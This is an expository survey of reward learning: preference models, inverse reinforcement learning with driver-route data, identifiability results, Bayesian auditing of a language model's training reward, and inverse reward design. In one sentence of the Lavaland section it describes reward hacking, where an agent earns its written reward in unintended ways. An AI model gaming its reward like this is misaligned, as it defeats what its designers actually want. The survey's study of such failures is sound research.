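# Inferring human values from judgements: reward inference, preference learning and compression into rules

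## What is inferred, and from what evidence

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from what they do, choose or say. It usually produces a reward function, which assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, with higher numbers meaning better. Engineers adopted it because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Its best-known use today is in chatbots. Developers pay people to compare answers, then train the chatbot towards the kind of answer those people preferred, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Fewer researchers look for a short list of rules that accounts for the same judgements and is easier to read than a number. Both approaches assume that people's judgements reveal something about what they valued.

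Inferring values from a choice is hard because people can make the same choice for different reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators (the people who supply the judgements). A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One model replies with 356 words of numbered factors to consider, and another replies in 53 words that it depends on the individual's personal preference. The annotators disagreed about which reply was better. An annotator who picked the short one may have wanted a quick answer, may have thought it right to leave the matter to the recipient's taste, or may have disliked the numbered list but been content with ordinary prose of the same length.

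This ambiguity is common. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to suggest reasons for 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people compared the answers of two models. It gave two reasons for most choices. Clarity applied to 48% of the choices, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and concision to 15%. When 50 other people reviewed a sample, they accepted the suggested reason more than 70% of the time, but they hadn't made the original choices and were also guessing at the reasons.

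Collecting many ratings does not remove the problem either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Of the features it measured, length had the strongest association with the rating. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of additional length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. So a rater who gives longer answers higher ratings may care about length itself, or may care about facts and take length as a sign of them.

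Some datasets record more than a choice between two responses. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators grade each pair from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction and justify the grade in a sentence or two. They calculated each pair's overall preference by averaging the three grades that agreed most and rounding the result to a whole number, without using the written reasons.

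### Environments, policies and rewards

To treat a choice as evidence, an analyst needs a description of the options. The standard description is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation after an action, a reward function, and a length of time to plan for. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present situation and the action, not on how the agent reached that situation.

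Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write it as

M = ⟨S, A, T, r, H⟩

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) the probability of the next state, r the reward function from states to real numbers, and H the number of steps. A policy is a way of acting: for every state and time step, it gives a probability for each action. A trajectory, ξ, is one complete run through the environment. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the reward of a run is a weighted sum of its features, r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) might count the grass and dirt cells a robot crosses, and w says how much each matters. Inferring the reward then comes down to inferring w.

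*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a chatbot in the same terms. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the language model. After "The color of the sky", for example, the model chooses "is" and then "blue", and the environment only appends each token to the text. Everything in the tuple is known except r, which has to come from human data.

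Their version also includes a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. A correct answer of 300 tokens is worth the same as a correct one of 300,000 if the factor is 1, and more if the factor is lower. We therefore can't tell from our annotator's click whether her preference for brevity comes from the reward or the discount.

### From a choice to a belief about the reward

The reasoning from choice back to reward usually follows Bayes' rule. The analyst begins with a prior, P(r), a probability for each candidate reward function before any choice comes in. The likelihood, P(c | r), is the probability that a person with reward function r would make choice c. Multiply the two, rescale so that the results sum to one, and the outcome is the posterior, the analyst's belief after seeing the choice:

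P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The likelihood needs a theory of how people choose. A perfectly rational person would always take the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward function altogether. The usual remedy is to suppose that people are Boltzmann-rational, so that they choose worse options less often but not never:

P(c) = exp(β · value of c) / Σ exp(β · value of c′)

The sum runs over all the options c′, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose the short reply is worth 2 to the annotator and the long one 1. At β = 0.5 she picks the short reply with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰·⁵) = 2.72/(2.72 + 1.65), about 62%. At β = 5 the probability is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁵), about 99.3%. At β = 0 she is equally likely to pick either reply, and at a negative β she is more likely to pick the worse one.

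We can apply the rule to the necklace example using four candidate reward functions with equal priors: the three readings above and a fourth on which the annotator values thoroughness. Under each function, the favoured answer is worth 1 more than the other and β = 1, so she picks the favoured answer 73% of the time. In a hypothetical second comparison, she picks a short numbered list over a long passage of prose, where both answers leave the matter to the recipient's taste.

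| What she values | Prior | After the necklace choice | After the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Leaving it to the recipient's taste | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Prose over lists | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Thoroughness | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The necklace choice is evidence against thoroughness, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three readings. Having ten thousand more annotators choose between the same two replies wouldn't distinguish between them either. The second pair does, because the readings predict different choices there. The conclusions we can draw from a set of comparisons therefore depend heavily on which options were paired.

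Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from the idea that people settle for a good enough option. If we assume only how far a person falls short of the best reward on average, the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least further information, is the Boltzmann distribution. The larger the shortfall, the lower β.

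Another derivation starts from an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) assumes that the odds of a over b depend only on the difference d in their values, and writes these odds as ψ(d). The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing function that satisfies this is an exponential. The proof requires at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom, so the exponential is more of a convention when annotators only ever see pairs.

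The axiom also fails for options that resemble one another. When someone chooses between two equally good answers, the rule predicts an even split. Adding a near-copy of one answer changes the prediction to a third each, so that answer and its near-copy together get two thirds of the choices, though nobody's values have changed. Pitis proposes the axiom as a standard for designing artificial agents, which is a weaker claim than saying that people obey it.

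Two further limits follow from the formula. The choice probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every value, or if we double every value and halve β. Only the product of β and the reward differences is therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it uniquely if the model's assumptions hold. We can't tell from the choices whether an annotator has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weak preferences but chooses carefully.

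Developers typically hold β constant across annotators and comparisons, which treats every departure from the reward as random noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that many departures go in the same direction. For example, most people who read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely a choice is to reflect such a bias, and lower β for that comparison. Their β stays between 0 and 1, so a suspect choice counts for less but never as evidence for the opposite. Their test questions have an answer that can be treated as unbiased. There is no such answer for necklaces, so somebody has to decide in advance whether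 a preference for short replies is a bias or a value.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

So far the evidence has been a choice between two things on a screen. Jeon and colleagues argue that much other behaviour has the same form once we consider what the person could have done instead. Their method specifies a set of alternatives and a grounding function that translates each alternative into robot behaviour. The grounding function is needed because the reward function assigns numbers to trajectories, not to sentences or button presses. The Boltzmann rule then gives the likelihood.

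| Evidence | Set of alternatives | What each alternative stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs on show | The run itself |
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have performed | The run itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned run, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button, or doing nothing | Standing still from that moment, or carrying on as planned |
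| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any run that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The runs it would produce in the environment the designer had in mind |

Two rows correspond to research fields of their own. Learning from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour such as the routes drivers take. The last row corresponds to inverse reward design (IRD), in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the imperfect reward a designer writes down (the proxy reward) as evidence about the reward that captures what she wants (the true reward).

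In the instruction row, the evidence includes what the person could have said but didn't. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves, but someone who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. Since that instruction was among the alternatives, under the rule the person's choice not to give it is evidence that they don't want the robot to stay put.

The weakness is that for most rows nobody observes the set of options the person chose from. In a comparison both options are on the screen, but in a demonstration the analyst has to assume what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse inference. If a driver has never heard of the quiet lane by the river, her taking the main road is no sign that she dislikes rivers, but an analyst who includes the lane among her options will conclude that she does.

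Some kinds of feedback also fit the recipe better than others. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends it to ratings by treating the possible scores as the alternatives. Every score stands for the same run, so the Boltzmann rule alone makes a 2 and a 9 equally probable whatever the reward. A rating is therefore uninformative without an added assumption about how people use the scale. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) keeps the alternatives in the table for comparisons and the off switch, but treats a demonstration as a series of separate choices, one per action, and multiplies their Boltzmann probabilities.

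The common form lets researchers combine different kinds of evidence. If the choices are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, each with its own β. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to trade off efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights, fixed a true reward in advance and derived the person's feedback from it. They assumed perfect rationality, so each piece of feedback eliminated the candidates inconsistent with it. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments left many candidates, some of which produced bad behaviour in two test environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only candidates that produced correct behaviour in all four environments. More than one candidate remained, so the feedback had determined what the arm should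 do in those environments but not the exact weights.

### A score or a rule

These methods all infer a function that returns numbers. For chatbots it is typically a reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons to score responses, which might give the short necklace reply 1.3 and the long one 0.3. A reward model can score any new response immediately and can capture patterns that nobody could put into words, but it gives no reason for its scores. The alternative is to infer a stated rule, such as "prefer the shorter answer". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, search for a constitution, a short list of such principles in plain language, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Related work looks for the shortest description of the judgements, counting both the rule and its exceptions. A person can read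 a rule, dispute it and edit it. However, a rule loses detail, quite different lists may reproduce the choices equally well, and someone or something has to apply the rule, which leaves room for interpretation at every step. A rule also specifies a reason for the choice, which a score need not do. "Prefer the shorter answer" fits only one of the three readings of the necklace choice, and if the annotator actually objected to numbered lists, the rule predicts her choice correctly but gets her reason wrong.

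## Inferring a reward from behaviour: drivers' routes

People's behaviour is evidence about their values even when nobody has asked them for a judgement. A driver who takes a longer route to avoid the motorway may dislike fast traffic, or may just remember last week's roadworks. The reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers from the detour depends on the analyst's theory of how drivers choose a route.

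### Which rewards make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) began with the simplest theory, that the person always acts optimally. Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the actions the person actually takes, Pₐ the same table for some other action, and γ the discount factor. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition from the values of the states. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the person goes next:

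V = R + γP₁V, and so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a place of higher expected value, or P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

with the inequality holding in every state.

Suppose a town has three places, home, café and office, with a road between each pair, and a driver always goes to the office and stays there, wherever she starts. With γ = 0.9, the office has a value of 10 times its reward, and the café has a value of its own reward plus 9 times the office's. Going to the office is at least as good as going to the café if 10 × office ≥ café + 9 × office, or office ≥ café. In the same way, office ≥ home. A complete record of her driving therefore shows only that she values the office at least as much as the other two places. It doesn't show whether she prefers the café to home, or whether she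 likes the office at all, since rewards of −5 for home and the café and −4 for the office would also fit.

A reward of zero everywhere also fits. It makes the left side of the condition zero whatever the person does, so every policy is optimal under it, including the observed one.

Ng and Russell chose the candidate reward under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the largest margin, summed over the states. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the size of the rewards must be capped, because otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty from this total, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

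In the three-place town, with rewards capped at 1, a λ of 1 gives the office a reward of 1 and the other two places −1, while a λ of 2 gives the office 1 and the others 0. At a λ of 4, all the rewards are zero again. The driver's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so whether she seems to dislike her home depends on λ, the penalty the analyst chose. Ng and Russell call their criteria heuristics.

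### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real drivers take wrong turns, and a city has too many road segments to give each its own reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to match an expert's performance, which is easier than recovering the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner whose routes have the same average features as the expert's gets the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, although it may never recover the expert's reward function. The method can therefore be enough to build a car that drives well without showing what the driver cared about.

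Matching the averages also does not determine a single mixture of routes, because many mixtures have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a principle from statistics to choose among them.

They describe each path ζ by its feature counts f_ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give it the reward θᵀf_ζ, where θ holds the weights. The model has to assign a probability P(ζ) to each path so that the expected counts equal the average counts f̃ in the observed trips:

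Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃

Among all the distributions that satisfy this, they take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which favours no path beyond what the feature counts require. To find it, attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features, μ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one) and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θᵀf_ζ + μ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

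P(ζ) = exp(θᵀf_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with whole routes as the options and β folded into the weights. The multipliers that enforce the matching turn out to be the reward weights.

To fit θ, the analyst maximises the log-probability of the observed trips. Its gradient is the difference between the observed and the predicted feature counts:

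∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

Suppose there are two routes to the airport, one with a single left turn and one with three, and drivers take the first on 80% of trips, for an average of 1.4 left turns per trip. At a starting weight of 0, the model predicts an even split and an average of 2, so the gradient is −0.6 and the weight on left turns falls. It stops at −0.69, where the model also predicts 80%. At that weight, each extra left turn halves the odds of a route. If the first route is also two miles shorter, a weight on miles explains the trips equally well, however many trips are observed.

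The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road segment, which is enough to compute the gradient. Their version for environments where chance also affects what happens next assumes that this randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart later replaced that version with maximum causal entropy.

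### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on what was, to their knowledge, the largest IRL problem attempted by 2008. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. Their map of the area around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. Each route was described by 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each class of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind.

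Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judged by road speeds | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
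| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the driver's route clearly better than every alternative, so it works poorly when drivers are imperfect and no such weights exist. The action-by-action model applies the Boltzmann rule at each junction instead of to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-by-action model gives the third route 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. A route's probability under the action-by-action model therefore depends on how many junctions it passes through. Maximum entropy still has the Boltzmann rule's problem with near-copies, because it counts two routes that differ by a single block as two full options.

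The learned weights clearly improved on the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. They beat the best rival by only about one percentage point of distance, though the difference was statistically significant. The weights are harder to interpret as evidence of what drivers value. Ziebart and colleagues suppose that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but none of these is among the 22 features. A large penalty for each mile of local road could reflect slow traffic or the strain of watching for pedestrians. All 25 drivers also share a single set of weights, so the weights can't show whether some drivers dislike left turns more than others.

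### What perfect data leave undetermined

More trips and better features would fix some of this. Other ambiguities would remain even if the analyst knew the probability of every action in every state. The best known is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward of moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the three-place town, let R be 1 for each step spent at the office and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 100 at the café and 0 at the other two places.

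| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 0 | 0 |
| Home to café | 0 | 90 |
| Café to office | 0 | −100 |
| Staying at the office | 1 | 1 |
| Total for going straight to the office and staying | 9 | 9 |
| Total for going by way of the café | 8.1 | 90 − 90 + 8.1 = 8.1 |

The driver is indifferent to the café under R, but under R′ she loves arriving there and hates leaving. She leaves one step after arriving, so discounting reduces the loss of 100 to 90, which cancels the gain of 90 from arriving. The same cancellation happens on every path, so the total reward changes only by −Φ of the starting state. That change is the same whichever route she takes, so she behaves identically under both rewards.

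Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out everything about a reward that stays ambiguous under three common theories of behaviour. Besides potential shaping, they identified a second kind of change, which moves reward between the outcomes of one action while keeping the expected reward the same. If a turn leads to a green or a red light with equal probability, a reward of 1 for green and −1 for red produces the same driving as 0 for both. The reward for a transition that can't happen, such as crossing a bridge that doesn't exist, can be anything.

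| Theory of the person | What her behaviour leaves undetermined | What it determines in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes an optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The best policies |
| Boltzmann-rational at each step | Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximises causal entropy | Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes | The ranking of all policies |

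The last theory adds a bonus for keeping one's actions random, which makes plans that depend on perfect execution less attractive. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster journey with several connections.

Drivers who make mistakes reveal more about their reward than drivers who never do, because a perfect driver shows only which route is best. If a driver sometimes takes the second-best route and hardly ever the third, the frequencies also show how much better each route is than the next.

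The last column holds only for the environment in which the analyst watched her. If he has inferred R′ and plans with γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, going straight to the office is now worth 8.09, and going by way of the café is worth 90 − 89 + 7.20 = 8.20. The best plan under R′ is now to shuttle between the office and the café forever, while the best plan under R is still to go to the office and stay.

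Skalse and Abate prove that this can always happen. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike. If actions make some difference to what happens next, then after any change in the discount factor, however slight, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour lie as much as 1 apart. This holds under all three theories and for any observed behaviour. The same is true if any of the transition probabilities change. When the city builds the bridge, the inferred reward for crossing it may be any number.

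These are worst-case results over every possible reward function. A Φ of 100 on a café is contrived, and Ziebart's 22 weights couldn't represent most such changes. An analyst may reasonably rule out strange rewards in advance, but the driver's behaviour doesn't rule them out.

### When the theory of the person is wrong

Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the analyst's theory can be before the inference fails. If he wants the ranking of all policies and assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver, he can safely be wrong only about β, since a wrong β just rescales the reward. If he needs only the best policy, the same assumption works for any driver who tries every action at least occasionally and takes the best one more often than any other. Under the causal-entropy theory, he can likewise be wrong about the size of the bonus, but under the optimality theory he can't safely be wrong about anything.

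Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities have the worst consequences. Under all three theories, any error in either means the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to have even the right optimal policy. This matters in practice because most IRL methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, whereas behavioural research suggests that people's discount rates fall with delay (a later section covers people who are systematically irrational).

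A person may also have her own, incorrect idea of the transition probabilities. The driver who has never heard of the quiet lane by the river, for example, plans with an incomplete map. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal, and propose inferring it together with the reward. If T̃ stands for the transitions as the person understands them and ζ for her path, Bayes' rule becomes

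P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They also bound the loss from ignoring the construal, which can be as large as γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward times the greatest mismatch between T and T̃. The first factor is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as people plan further ahead.

Rane and colleagues tested the idea on three grid mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid blocks. Some blocks had notches that a walker could pass through. They simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and knowledge of the notches. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but overlooked the notches, so she could reach pink in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. Standard IRL inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

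One hundred people then watched the same walks. In the hardest case, 70% named the right goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with those of standard IRL, though these correlations rest on only four cases. Participants had been told in the instructions that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's ignorance when they know to look for it, but not how often they do so unprompted.

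The joint model succeeded because in one maze the walker could reach pink without using a notch. In the other two mazes, a walker who prefers yellow behaves the same as one who prefers pink but overlooks the notches. Adding the person's beliefs to the inference removes a false assumption, but it also adds explanations that an analyst can distinguish only in the right environments. Rane and colleagues knew in advance that a walker might miss the notches, whereas an analyst watching a real commuter would have to guess what the commuter might miss.

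### Recovering what a language model was trained for

Nobody can check a reward inferred from people's behaviour against the true one, but researchers can choose a reward for a language model, train the model on it and see whether IRL recovers it. Joselowitz and colleagues used IRL in 2025 to reconstruct the training goals of language models. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues object that such methods usually return a single estimate, although many rewards could explain the same behaviour. Their method returns a probability distribution over rewards.

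In the main experiment they trained models to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity classifier in place of human annotators. The true reward was therefore the negative of the classifier's score. For each prompt they took a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model, o⁺, and one from the same model before this training, o⁻. They treated the first as the preferred one and modelled the preference as

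P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α θᵀ[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so this is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with α in place of β. The features φ are averages of the language model's internal states, and θ contains the weights to infer. Bou and colleagues started with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

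On the toxicity task, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's continuation higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion parameters) and 77.3% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. A perfect score is unlikely because the trained model's text may not be the less toxic one in every pair. When scoring single texts, the larger model's reward placed a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one about 92% of the time, compared with 83% for the smaller model's. Bou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward for helpfulness, and the pairwise figures were 72.5% for the smaller model and 72.9% for the larger, so the larger model was hardly any better at this vaguer objective.

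The five rounds also made the posterior much narrower. The logarithm of its volume fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five, while pairwise accuracy barely changed, at about 76% and 75%. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the sequential updates reduce ambiguity. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data are used all at once or in five parts. If both runs used the same pairs, the narrowing must come from the approximation or the extra optimisation steps, not from more evidence about the reward.

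A more demanding test retrained the original model using the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the 1B model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. The test can therefore expose a bad reward, but passing it is weaker evidence that the reward is the true one because, as with Abbeel and Ng's driver, different rewards can produce equally good behaviour in the setting where the analyst inferred them.

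Bou and colleagues also tested whether the variance of the inferred reward can show when the method's answer is unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and used the variance to pick out the affected outputs. The variance ranked an affected output above a clean one 86% to 88% of the time, while the toxicity classifier's score did so 55% to 58% of the time, little better than chance. The variance also correlated with a text's distance from the training data, at 0.989. When the reward is linear in fixed features, variance rises with distance almost by construction, so it mainly measures how unfamiliar a text is. The method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, so the posterior can be narrow even when the true reward is not one of them.

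## Inferring the intended reward from a written one: the Lavaland experiment

An engineer can also skip the demonstrations and write the reward function herself, but it tends to leave something out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target over dirt paths and grass. Her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass. She did not think of lava, so a robot that maximises this function will drive through it. They call this a negative side effect. In reward hacking, a related failure, the agent earns the written reward in a way nobody intended, like a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more.

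Inverse reward design (IRD) infers the true reward from the written one, called the proxy. It assumes that the designer is more likely to write a proxy the better it makes the robot behave, judged by the true reward, in the environment she has in mind. The assumption covers only that environment. If two proxies produce the same behaviour there, she is equally likely to write either, so her choice between them is no evidence about what she wants.

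### The designer model

Let w* be the weights of the true reward, w̃ the weights Alice writes, and M̃ the training environment, meaning the one she has in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that she expects the robot to choose routes by the maximum-entropy rule of the previous section, using w̃ as its reward. The average features of those routes, such as the number of grass cells crossed, form a list φ̃. By the true reward, this behaviour is worth w*ᵀφ̃, and the designer model is

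P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

This is the Boltzmann rule with proxies as the options, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for any candidate w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)

The normalising constant Z̃(w) sums exp(β wᵀφ̃) over every proxy Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. It measures how well those proxies would have done overall if w were the true reward. We can't drop it, because it differs between candidates for w. Without it, a candidate that gave a high reward to everything would seem to explain any proxy.

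The constant is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies, and finding φ̃ for each one means working out how the robot would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans the robot's behaviour under each and sums over the sample. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself among the proxies. The other sums over routes ξ instead of proxies:

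Z(w) = (Σ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)))^β

With this constant, the posterior is the same as maximum-entropy IRL would give after β demonstrations with average features φ̃. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then runs IRL as if she had demonstrated that behavior β times. The more it trusts her skill, the larger β is.

### A training map without lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. The short route crosses two dirt cells and two grass cells, and the long one crosses six dirt cells. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1. The true weight on grass is either −1 or −3, and the true weight on lava is −10, 0 or +10. This gives six candidates, which have equal priors. Alice can write any of the six as her proxy, and for simplicity we assume the robot always takes the best route under it. She writes −3 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the long route.

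If the true weight on grass is −3, the long route is worth −6 and the short one −8. If it is −1, the long route is still worth −6 but the short one is worth −4. Three of the six proxies lead to each route, so with β = 1

P(her proxy | grass −3) = e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁸) = 0.29

P(her proxy | grass −1) = e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁴) = 0.04

The numerators are the same because the long route has no grass on it. All the evidence about grass therefore comes from the normalising constant, which compares the route she got with the one she could have had. The six likelihoods already sum to one, so they are also the posterior:

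| True weight on grass | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Alice's proxy is good evidence that she dislikes grass, but each lava weight is exactly as probable as it was before she wrote anything. A more skilful Alice wouldn't help. At β = 5, the probability that the grass weight is −3 rises above 99.99%, and the lava weights still have a third each. (Preference datasets have the same gap when an attribute never differs between the two responses, as a later section shows.)

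Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning with pragmatics, the study of how people interpret words in context. We usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In Bayesian models of this inference, a speaker chooses her words with a literal listener in mind, and a second listener infers what she meant from her choice. In IRD, the literal listener is a robot that maximises the proxy, and Alice is the speaker. Unlike in the apples example, though, we can't infer from Alice's 0 for lava that she doesn't mind it, because writing −10 instead wouldn't have changed what the robot did in her training map.

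### Planning for the worst case

A robot with this posterior may still drive into the lava. Suppose that on a new map the direct route crosses two dirt cells and one lava cell, while a detour crosses five dirt cells. Under Alice's proxy, the direct route is worth −2 and the detour −5. The average of the three lava weights is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward calculates the same values and takes the direct route. In general, maximising expected reward over a posterior is the same as maximising the posterior's mean reward, so the robot's uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect its choice.

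Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose reward is highest under the least favourable weights in the sample:

best route = argmax over ξ of min over w of wᵀφ(ξ)

In the new map the worst case for the direct route is −12, so the robot takes the detour.

The route chosen under this rule depends on the point from which rewards are measured, whereas the route with the highest expected reward does not. Relative to the detour, the direct route is worth −7, +3 or +13, depending on the lava weight. If the robot measures rewards from the detour, the direct route's worst case is −7, so the robot takes the detour. If it measures them from the direct route, the detour's worst case is −13, so the robot drives through the lava. The robot's beliefs are the same in both cases, so someone has to choose the reference point.

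"Inverse Reward Design" considers three reference points for reward. If the starting state is given zero reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the average features of the training behaviour are given zero reward, it tends to repeat what it would have done in training. The third option subtracts a measure of how much reward is available on all routes. The reference point based on training behaviour worked best in a preliminary comparison, and the paper suggests that this was because most test maps still had a route resembling the training ones. In our example, this reference point leads the robot to take the detour, since the training route has no lava and is worth −6 whatever the lava weight.

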